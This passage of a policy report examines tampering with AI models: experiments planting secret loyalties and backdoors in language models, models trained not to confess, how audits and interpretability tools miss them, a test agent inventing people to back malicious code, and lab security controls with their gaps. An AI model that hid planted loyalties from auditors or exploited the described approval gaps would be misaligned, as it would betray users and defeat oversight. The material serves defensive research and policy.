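| Draganov and colleagues, direct questions | The ability to question the model | 100% for a simple preference; much lower for the backdoored version | 30% on a clean model |

Lamerton and Roger's Petri tests produced false alarms because the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts. In their short fixed tests, the researchers confirmed only 71 of the 106 answers that an AI judge flagged as evidence of loyalty. They then tested whether auditors could tell the real beneficiary from other politicians. In one set of tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, the loyalty showed up 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four others. Comparing politicians in this way is more informative than a single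 suspicious answer.

However, auditors first have to guess whom a model might be loyal to. If a lab considers 100 possible beneficiaries and 50 conditions that might activate a loyalty, and runs 20 audits for each combination, it would need 100,000 audits. The lab could run fewer by starting with the actors most likely to have had access, but it might then miss an unexpected one.

The 30% false-alarm rate in Draganov and colleagues' tests would also be a problem if auditors relied on a single answer. A lab could compare how often the new model and a trusted earlier checkpoint give odd answers, but this works only if that checkpoint is clean. Petri barely distinguished the altered models from the clean one, even when the planted preference had no trigger.

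Favouritism doesn't prove tampering either. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. An auditor who found the same pattern would still have to work out whether someone had planted it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger set of models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

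With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text. With summaries of Petri transcripts, the overall success rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with ordinary chat access, although the summaries helped with behaviour that tended to emerge over several turns.

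Detection depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they trained a model on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool found it more than 80% of the time. The tool helped much less when the model learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if the researchers also used the stronger method of training against confession. An attacker could choose the method that is harder to detect, so the average of 58% may be too optimistic.

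Every model in that comparison had a hidden behaviour to find, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than it would be for a lab that has to decide whether to cancel a release. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025, and a more capable auditor might do better.

### Whether looking inside the model helps

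Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity as well as its answers, which should help when a model conceals its behaviour. Some early results were promising. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave teams different levels of access to models with hidden objectives. Lamerton and Roger report that some teams could recover the objectives with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns that people can try to label. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

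In a separate 2024 experiment, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect sleeper agents from their internal activity. It is not known whether this would work on a model trained to evade such a classifier.

Sheshadri and colleagues found less benefit from interpretability tools. The tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little help with any type of model. One method meant to make the models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

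The agent sometimes failed even when a tool produced useful evidence, because it did not use the tool enough, could not separate the evidence from noise or did not draw the right conclusion. Skilled people might do better with the same tools. Banerjee and Aarne say that looking inside a model can often reveal backdoors that questioning it misses, but these results suggest that labs can't yet rely on this method.

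Labs keep checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, which these auditors mostly lacked. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which could narrow the search to what changed. For replaced weights, a lab could compare the suspect file with the last checkpoint it trusts. The change might be obvious, but staff would still need to work out how it affects the model's behaviour.

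### Whether a complex, lasting loyalty is possible

Sceptics can reasonably object that nobody has publicly demonstrated a complex secret loyalty that lasts through a frontier model's normal training. Lamerton and Roger's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they added the loyalty after its normal training. The loyalty also became less reliable in unfamiliar conversations, and their models with diluted poison displayed it in only 3 of 300 Petri audits. Draganov and colleagues planted a preference, not a plan to advance someone's interests.

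The experimental models may also differ from models that a lab compromises by accident or that an attacker with full access alters. The studies by Lamerton and Roger and by Sheshadri and colleagues both used LoRA, and full training might make hidden behaviour more durable or easier to notice. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker. That judgement may already be out of date, because AISI's test agent, which invented several people to support its malicious code, showed some of the planning that a sophisticated loyalty would need.

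The lack of a public demonstration is also only weak evidence that such a loyalty is impossible. Few people outside the labs can train a frontier model, and a lab that planted a loyalty in one might not publish the result. The audits described above would often have missed an existing loyalty.

An attacker may not need anything so complex. A coding model with a simple trigger could do great damage by adding security flaws only to certain government projects, and *Sleeper Agents* planted something close to that in 2024. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that an outsider could create a scheming agent by publishing poisoned web pages, but it gives much less reason to doubt that an insider, or someone able to replace the weights, could plant a narrow backdoor.

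## Security measures that protect a model from tampering

Tests of a finished model often miss hidden behaviour, so a lab also has to prevent unauthorised changes or keep records that expose them. Published security standards for AI labs include many measures that help, although most are designed mainly to prevent theft.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND compiled its benchmarks for SL1 to SL5 with the help of more than 30 experts, including security staff at frontier labs. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table lists some of these measures, sorted by whether they also hinder tampering. The sorting is not RAND's.

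| Level and attacker | Measures that also hinder tampering | Measures mainly against copying |
|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs | Multi-factor login, single sign-on, access logs, and a rule that people get only the access their work requires | Basic encryption of stored weights |
| SL2: individual professionals | Hardware keys, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews, bug bounties | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; tracking of every copy |
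| SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorisation, an insider-threat programme, a software inventory, frequent comparison of machines with a clean reference setup | Interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them; limits on queries per login |
| SL4: most state operations | A list of programs allowed to run, stricter rules on how suppliers build software, hardware protection for logs | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights while in use |
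| SL5: top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | Constant response times, so that timing reveals nothing about the model |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for preventing tampering. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Multi-party authorisation first appears at SL3, so a lab could meet every SL2 benchmark and still let one employee change a model alone.

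Higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND reasons that the strongest attackers have many zero-days, so a lab should expect some of its barriers to fail. Extra spending on defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another, since a bribed administrator can still compromise a lab with excellent network security.

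### The SL5 standard

Several SL5 measures did not exist when RAND published its report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of detailed requirements for the level, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, data-centre companies and government specialists. The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. It builds on an American government catalogue of security controls.

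Unlike RAND's report, the standard aims to protect integrity as well as confidentiality. It also covers the inputs that an attacker could poison.

A lab that followed the standard would train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of that network that each occupy a single building. Computers in an enclave would run only tested and signed code, and researchers could not write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents could try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. The lab would hold data from outside in a staging area until automated screening cleared it, and people would review anything the screening flagged.

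Some of the most demanding requirements do little against tampering. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, but like RAND's limits on outgoing data, this barely hinders a tamperer. Shielded server racks block radio signals that could leak information, but they don't stop anyone from changing a file. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also focuses on theft, arguing for hardware-enforced protection of weights mainly because a thief could erase years of technological advantage or strip out a model's safeguards.

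The standard's main weakness against tampering is its data screening. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and filters failed to find subliminal poison in Draganov and colleagues' experiments. The standard requires labs to record which version of a detector screened which data, so that they can screen the data again when detectors improve. Rescreening would help a lab find poison it had missed, but would not remove the poison's effects from a model already trained on it.

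The standard also lets each lab decide which actions need two people's approval, with an emphasis on operations involving protected models and their encryption keys. A lab could meet this requirement and still let one person edit private post-training data or a grader. To protect against tampering, the lab would have to require two people's approval for changes to anything that shapes the weights.

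### Security levels for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for protecting the techniques and know-how that improve AI models. Each level adds measures to the RAND security level with the same number. An insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so many of the added measures only protect secrecy and would not stop an intruder from editing a grader. These include clear desks, soundproof rooms, and false information planted to trace leaks.

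Other measures protect the code that contains the insights, and therefore the models it trains. ISL3 includes locking each outside component to a specific version, auditing those components, and granting administrator rights only when someone needs them. OpenAI had failed to lock a component to a specific version in the signing process that ran the malicious Axios library.

ISL4 adds reproducible builds, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, and a continuously updated list of software components. It also requires employees to take holidays and rotate jobs, because irregularities may surface when someone else takes over the work. For instance, an employee who had been adjusting a grader by hand every week could not easily continue while a colleague did the job. ISL5 would keep the most sensitive insights on isolated networks and bar anyone from working in more than one top-level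 compartment.

Compartments limit each person to the information their work requires, which can both help and hinder a tamperer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing data filters among several teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They warn that this slows work and concentrates power in the few people who understand it. Compartments also reduce the number of colleagues who might notice a strange edit. At ByteDance, someone investigating a failed job reportedly found the suspicious code because they could look at another person's machine.

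Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. That may make sense for preventing theft, but it could leave the lab more exposed to tampering, because the training code could be much easier to reach than the weights it produces.

### How many people can change a model

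Standards for preventing theft focus on who can read the weights. To prevent tampering, a lab should also count how many people can change each of the model specification, training code, graders, datasets, checkpoints and release system. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Restricting write access should be less contentious, because many researchers need to run a model but few need to overwrite the approved copy.

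The effect of multi-party authorisation depends heavily on the number of people who can approve a change. Suppose that an intruder has a probability p of compromising any given account in a year, and that the accounts are independent. If any of n people can make a change alone, the intruder's chance of getting at least one suitable account follows the same formula as for the routes into a lab's network:

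1 − (1 − p)^n

If the change needs two accounts, one has to subtract the probability of getting exactly one:

1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

With p at 0.1%, the yearly risk is about 39% if any of 500 people can act alone, and about 9% if two of them must approve each change. If only 20 people can approve changes and each change still needs two approvals, the risk falls to about 0.02%. The other 480 could still propose changes.

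| People who can approve | Approvals needed | Yearly risk if accounts are independent | Yearly risk with a 1% chance of a login-system breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 39% | 40% |
| 500 | 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 20 | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.02% | 1% |

The second approval cuts the risk about fourfold among 500 people but about a hundredfold among 20, so the two restrictions work best together.

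The 0.1% is an assumption, and a determined state would concentrate on the 20 people who matter. If it had a 5% chance of compromising each of them, the risk when two approvals are required would be about 26%. But the formula also overstates the risk by counting any two compromises in the same year, when an intruder usually needs to control both accounts at once.

#### When one breach opens every account

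The last column of the table drops the assumption that accounts are independent. Most companies use single sign-on, which RAND includes at SL1. An intruder who controls that system may be able to log in as any two approvers. If the chance of such a breach is 1% a year, the risk with 20 people and two approvals rises from 0.02% to about 1%. Requiring a third approval would barely help, because the same breach would give the intruder all three accounts. The Hacktron researchers showed a milder form of this problem when a single fault in OpenAI's login system exposed several employees' accounts.

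Single sign-on is still useful because it gives the security team one place to require hardware keys and cut off a stolen account. A lab can keep it for ordinary logins but make approvals depend on something else. For example, each approver could sign changes with a key stored on a personal device, and the release system could check those signatures itself.

Threshold cryptography, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL3, splits one signing key among several people. For example, any two of 20 holders might be able to produce a valid signature together, but no one holds the whole key. An intruder who broke into the login system would still lack the required signatures. This protection fails if a single administrator can issue new keys or switch off the approval rule, so those actions also need two approvals.

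#### When the second person doesn't look

An intruder may need only one account if the second approver is careless. Suppose that colleagues approve one harmful edit in ten. Among 20 people, the intruder has about a 2% chance per year of getting one account and then a 10% chance of getting the edit approved, for a yearly risk of about 0.2%. That is ten times the risk of an intruder compromising two accounts. Careless review is plausible, since about half of pull requests at the business software company that He and colleagues studied received a human approval with no comment.

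Two real employees could also collude, or a chief executive could tell them both what to approve. The government catalogue behind the SL5 standard recommends rotating approvers to reduce collusion. A lab could also require one of the approvals to come from someone outside the project team, whose manager has no stake in the release.

### Making sure that approved code is the code that runs

After two people have approved a version of the training code, the lab has to ensure that its machines run that version. It can sign the code, as developers sign apps, and set the machines to reject anything without a valid signature. The ByteDance intern's colleagues reported finding edits in a machine's installed software, a problem that this would address. Settings files need signatures too, because an intruder could change the mixture of training data or the weight given to a grader without changing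 the code.

The draft SL5 standard would require AI chips to check code signatures themselves, so that an intruder who controlled the host computer could not substitute other code. Chips on sale when the draft appeared did not fully meet this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area of the computer's main processor to verify code, and chip makers did not promise security against physical attacks. Chip makers have to design new protections into a chip years before it goes on sale.

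A valid signature shows that code came from the lab's approved process, not that the code is safe. SolarWinds signed its own tampered software because hackers had altered it while the company was building it. Reproducible builds come out identical on separate machines, so the results will differ if an intruder has altered one of the machines. Comparing builds won't catch a harmful edit in the source code, so the lab still needs to review the code carefully.

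### Logs that nobody can rewrite

A lab also needs a record of who changed what. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to edit ordinary log files, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that allows data to be written once and then only read. The lab can also include in each log entry a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate the hashes, so the lab should regularly save the latest one somewhere the log's administrators can't access.

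Banerjee and Aarne propose that labs record who approved each release, what tests the lab ran and how the model was meant to behave. Recording the intended behaviour lets an investigator later compare it with what the model does.

Logs do not prevent tampering, and they help only if someone reads them. RAND's SL4 includes automatic alerts for unusual entries as well as hardware protection.

### Where the training data came from

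Provenance is the record of where something came from and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne propose that labs record the address and collection time of web data, and which model wrote each sample of synthetic data, which helps guard against subliminal learning. The lab would also log every filter and alteration, require several people to approve changes to a dataset, and regularly recalculate the hashes of stored files to check that they haven't changed. Keeping copies in separate places would let the lab restore a damaged dataset.

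These measures can reveal that someone edited a dataset after the lab collected it, but not that a web page contained poison from the start, because the page's address and date would be genuine. Provenance is still useful in that case because investigators who identify one poisoned source can find everything else that came from it and every model that trained on it.

Suppliers are harder to check because a lab may receive thousands of example answers from a contractor without knowing who wrote or edited them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping records of everyone who handled the data, or using cryptographic guarantees of its origin, but say methods for this need more research.

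They also recommend testing filters by planting samples that the filters should catch. If the approved filter normally stops 990 of 1,000 such samples and one day stops only 900, someone may have weakened or replaced it. However, a careful intruder could change the filter to exempt only their own documents, and it would still stop 990 of the planted samples. Comparing the filter's hash with the approved version's hash would catch that edit.

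### Finished weights and weights in training

Hashes are a good way to detect changes to finished weights. When the lab approves a model, it calculates the hash of the weight file and signs it together with a record of the training data, settings and test results. Whenever it copies the file, it can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the signed one.

Checking the weights against a known hash does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and nobody can predict the next hash. The lab can still hash and sign each checkpoint when it saves it, then check the file before resuming training from it. This would detect changes made to a checkpoint in storage, but not bad weights that tampered code produced before the checkpoint was saved.

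To close that gap, a lab could keep a full record of each training step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings and the random numbers used. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the run had 100,000 steps, storing one copy of the weights per step would alone take 200,000 terabytes.

Repeating only parts of the run would take less compute. If training were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave exactly the same weights, an auditor could start from one signed checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare hashes. Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and an intruder has interfered with 100 of them. Repeating 20 stretches chosen at random would have about an 88% chance of revealing the interference and would use about 2% of the run's compute. If the intruder needed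 to interfere with only one stretch, the chance would fall to 2%.

Labs can't generally repeat a training run exactly yet, because their training is not deterministic. Banerjee and Aarne consider exact repetition a promising research direction. Even an exact repeat would only confirm that the recorded code and data produced the recorded weights. If the data were poisoned, the auditor would get the same poisoned model.

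### Checking the model that users receive

An intruder who can't alter the approved weights file may try to replace the copies on the servers. Banerjee and Aarne propose periodically comparing the hash of the served weights with that of the approved ones, and having an independent party confirm the match at release. If the lab serves compressed versions of a model, each version needs its own approved hash, because compression changes the weights.

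If the serving software performs the check, an intruder who controls that software could make it return the approved hash while running different weights. Banerjee and Aarne therefore prefer a check through a channel that the hardware enforces. The SL5 standard takes a step toward this with remote attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it started with. A lab would need to extend that statement to cover the weights.

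The hash check confirms only that users receive the model the lab approved. If someone tampered with the model before approval, it will pass the check on every server, and the lab will depend on audits of the model's behaviour to detect the tampering.

The following table sets out which routes each measure closes or narrows.

| Measure | Routes it closes or narrows | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
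| Few people with write access | Stolen accounts, recruited employees | An attack on one of the remaining people |
| Multi-party authorisation | One stolen account or one rogue employee | A careless approver, two colluding employees, or control of the login system |
| Signed code and settings | Edits to the copies installed on training machines | Harmful code that reviewers approved, or a stolen signing key |
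| Reproducible builds | Changes made between review and installation | Harmful source code |
| Fixed versions of outside software | New malicious releases of free libraries | Malicious code already in the chosen version |
| Logs that nobody can rewrite | Removal of evidence | The change itself |
| Dataset provenance and write-once storage | Later edits to stored data | Data that was poisoned when the lab collected it |
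| Signed checkpoints | Altered or replaced weights in storage | Changes made by the training code as it runs |
| Checks on the served model | Replaced weights on the servers | Any tampering before approval |

### What the measures cost

Almost all public evidence on the expense and disruption of these measures is expert opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, ISL3 to cause noticeable restrictions, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a lab operates. The highest levels could involve bans on remote work, limits on researchers' travel, and on-site living quarters. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security was needed and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth it.

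In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that the strict compartmentalisation used in American secret programmes would be prohibitively costly for AI research. She also thought government security clearances were too slow for the industry, which employs many foreign researchers, and doubted that engineers would agree to move to remote data centres.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that the SL5 standard might also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. This restriction comes from the cap on outgoing data, which protects against copying.

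Measures against tampering seem cheaper on the whole. If a lab makes 1,000 changes a week to protected code and data, and a second approver spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 250 hours a week, or the work of about six full-time employees. Delays may cost more than the reviews themselves, since a researcher who needs approval at midnight might lose half a day. Signing and hashing mostly take engineering time to set up. The expensive exceptions are full records of every training step and reliable checks inside the chips, which depend on the manufacturers.

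Even small delays can lead people to look for ways around a rule. Banerjee and Aarne say that "productivity taxes" hold back adoption and call for easier-to-use versions of these measures. A lab could apply them first to the specification, reward code, filters and release system, which change less often than experimental code.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought that even the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker. Companies that want SL5 security may also refuse the isolation and supply-chain limits it requires, adopt weaker substitutes and call the result equivalent.

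SL5 may also take too long to reach. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that it could take five years of research and development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

Defenders of the goal reply that SL5 allows for some failures, since RAND defines it as a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations. Thiergart accepted that the work had started about three years late, but argued that labs could still succeed and would at least make attacks much more expensive. The standard's long list of unsolved problems supports the sceptics about the near future, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible. Partial progress would already protect a model from weaker states and criminals.

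Whether SL5 is achievable also matters less for tampering. Most of the measures in the table above belong to SL3 and SL4 or need no special level, so a lab can adopt them without settling that question.

### Where labs stand

Labs do not publish their security levels in enough detail for outsiders to confirm them. The most recent public estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap* (written after April 2026), puts frontier companies broadly at SL3 and therefore not secure against states. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment.

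*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated assessment of individual companies, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible. It also criticised Anthropic for excluding some insiders from the threats its security standard covers, shortly before the company had to meet that standard. It argued that many attackers can hack an insider, so a lab that is vulnerable to insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers.

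These estimates suggest progress from SL2 towards SL3, but different people made them, and none had published a test to support their number. The intrusions of 2026 also give reason to doubt the estimates. In July, three researchers with roughly OC2 resources reached OpenAI's main code repository, but a lab at SL3 should be able to stop much stronger attackers. SL3 only requires a lab to stop most attempts, so one success does not disprove the rating, and the researchers reportedly did not reach any weights.

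The ratings mostly describe how well labs protect their weights from theft, and a lab may guard its weights much better than the code and data that shape its next model. No public estimate covers tampering separately. Making one would require facts that labs have not published, such as how many people can single-handedly change the reward code and whether an attacker who controlled the login system could approve a release.

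## Who sets security requirements for labs, and who checks them

Frontier labs mostly set their own security requirements, in documents they can revise. Some laws now require labs to publish these documents, and outside evaluators have begun to work inside labs. Most of these arrangements were designed to address theft or dangerous misuse, so how well they protect against tampering depends on details such as which insiders they cover and who can inspect the lab's records.

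### What the labs promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Tampering appears mainly in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks developers should be able to resist unauthorised modification of any model that could substitute for scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. It expects this to require security roughly at RAND's SL4. For models that automate AI research, it also recommends restricting malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own, because it fears that less careful competitors would then determine how fast AI develops.

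Anthropic's existing protections are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes their security aim as stopping people from stealing the model's weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the standard's list of covered attackers, which includes criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

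Anthropic argued that dangerous misuse was more likely to come from a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. This argument may be reasonable for theft, but it doesn't apply to tampering, because one employee who tampers with a model can affect every user.

Anthropic's newer Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, covers more, defining security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models. Anthropic aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal whether someone has swapped the weights on the servers.

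In the same update, Anthropic said it no longer routinely checked samples of its post-training data and rewards against its constitution. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a recent rerun also found nothing. That could mean the data was clean or that the check could not detect a well-hidden change. Planting a few altered examples in the sample, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for data filters, would help show which is true.

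Anthropic describes the roadmap's targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing that its safeguards are adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company promises to make a good argument but decides for itself whether the argument is good. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in some cases, such as when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good enough.

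OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, names integrity as one of its security aims and lists weights, training data and customer data as assets to protect. Most of the specific measures concern weights, such as multi-party approval for access to unreleased models' weights. The framework states no rule for changing graders, reward code or the model specification, although OpenAI says its list of measures is incomplete. The company screens staff and contractors and monitors for unusual activity, but does not specify which outside attackers it expects to stop.

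Outside auditors check OpenAI's controls against SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two general standards for information security. These audits are useful evidence that a company operates the controls it describes. But many ordinary businesses pass the same audits, and passing doesn't show whether a lab could stop a foreign intelligence service or whether one researcher can change a grader without anyone else's approval.

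The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities. It justifies those levels mainly by the risk that someone will copy the weights, so it offers less guidance on who may change a model.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's security commitment names unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Developers that sign the code must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and check training data for signs of tampering.

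California's SB 53 addresses tampering more directly by requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The wording covers the weights but not everything that shapes them. If an intruder alters the reward code, the lab's own authorised training run changes the weights, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as unauthorised modification.

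New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's law, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | Training with more than 10^25 computing operations | More than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers, broadly as in California |
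| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

For a lab with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in Europe, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

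California's reporting rule counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab that found a secret loyalty before it hurt anyone might therefore not have to report the tampering under that part of the law. The European code's rule on serious breaches seems more useful, because investigators could learn of an intrusion while they still had a chance to trace it.

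None of these laws requires labs to reach a particular RAND security level. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require a security audit. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. But an evaluation of the finished model could miss hidden behaviour, as the experiments with planted loyalties showed. To look for tampering, an inspector would also need the training records.

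### The White House accord and later steps

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that hired a weak auditor would face mainly political and reputational pressure.

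OpenAI has since signed agreements with four independent evaluators and says these agreements support its commitments under the accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This is much closer to what a tampering investigation would need than access to a public chatbot. But the assessments mostly concern models that misbehave on their own, not people who tamper with them.

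California has also sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the July attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case may test how far a state can hold a lab responsible for its internal safety, although the incidents involved the behaviour of AI agents rather than an intruder altering a model.

### Voluntary standards or binding rules

Supporters argue that voluntary standards can keep pace with the technology. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that frontier AI does not require entirely new security practices and developers should adapt established ones, such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He deliberately did not endorse specific policies, so his testimony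 supports building on existing standards without opposing all regulation.

A company can revise its own rules faster than most legislatures could amend a law. Anthropic issued nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it says fixed lists of future security controls proved too rigid. But the freedom to revise its policy also allowed Anthropic, in 2025, to exclude more insiders from the threats the policy covers. Outsiders have little say in whether a revision strengthens or weakens protection.

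The basic argument for binding rules is that a lab may fall behind less cautious competitors if it spends heavily on security or delays a release, while users would suffer much of the harm from a tampered model. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough research and engineering on integrity. Anthropic makes a related argument about AI safety as a whole and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

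OpenAI also supports some binding requirements. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to require developers and model-hosting services to secure the systems they control. On 1 December 2026, it proposed shared standards under which labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding set capability limits. It did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company benefits from rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can, so its support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is good.

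Critics of binding rules argue that detailed requirements can become outdated or turn into paperwork. A law that requires 12-character passwords would do little for a lab whose main danger is a stolen sign-in token. Laws that mainly require labs to publish and follow their own frameworks avoid this problem, but they may reward a lab for promising less, since vague promises are easier to keep.

A law could instead require a result and let the lab choose the method. For example, it could forbid any single person from changing a frontier model's reward code, without specifying the software that enforces the rule. An inspector could test this by asking the lab to attempt such a change with only one person's approval. Such rules should stay useful longer than lists of security products, and their cost would be modest if they covered only the code and data that shape a model.

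### What governments could contribute

Intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that labs can't easily learn, and they have run similar operations themselves. Banerjee and Aarne propose four ways for the American government to use these advantages.

Banerjee and Aarne first recommend government-led red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a lab to find its weaknesses. Intelligence specialists would try to reach the lab's training data, computers and code. Private machine-learning firms would start with various levels of access and try to sabotage or subvert a model. Banerjee and Aarne separate the two tasks because few teams are good at both. The firms would work on copies of the training systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin an expensive model.

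The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, the government could require frontier developers to take part if they had large federal contracts or if it designated them as critical infrastructure. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an American government team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and helped lead the US to create Cyber Command.

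Such exercises would provide the evidence that public estimates of lab security lack. However, Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that copied systems are less realistic, and that they do not know how best to test poisoning during pre-training, because later training may remove its effects. They would also classify the results to stop attackers from using them and share only anonymised lessons, so the public would still not know which labs had failed.

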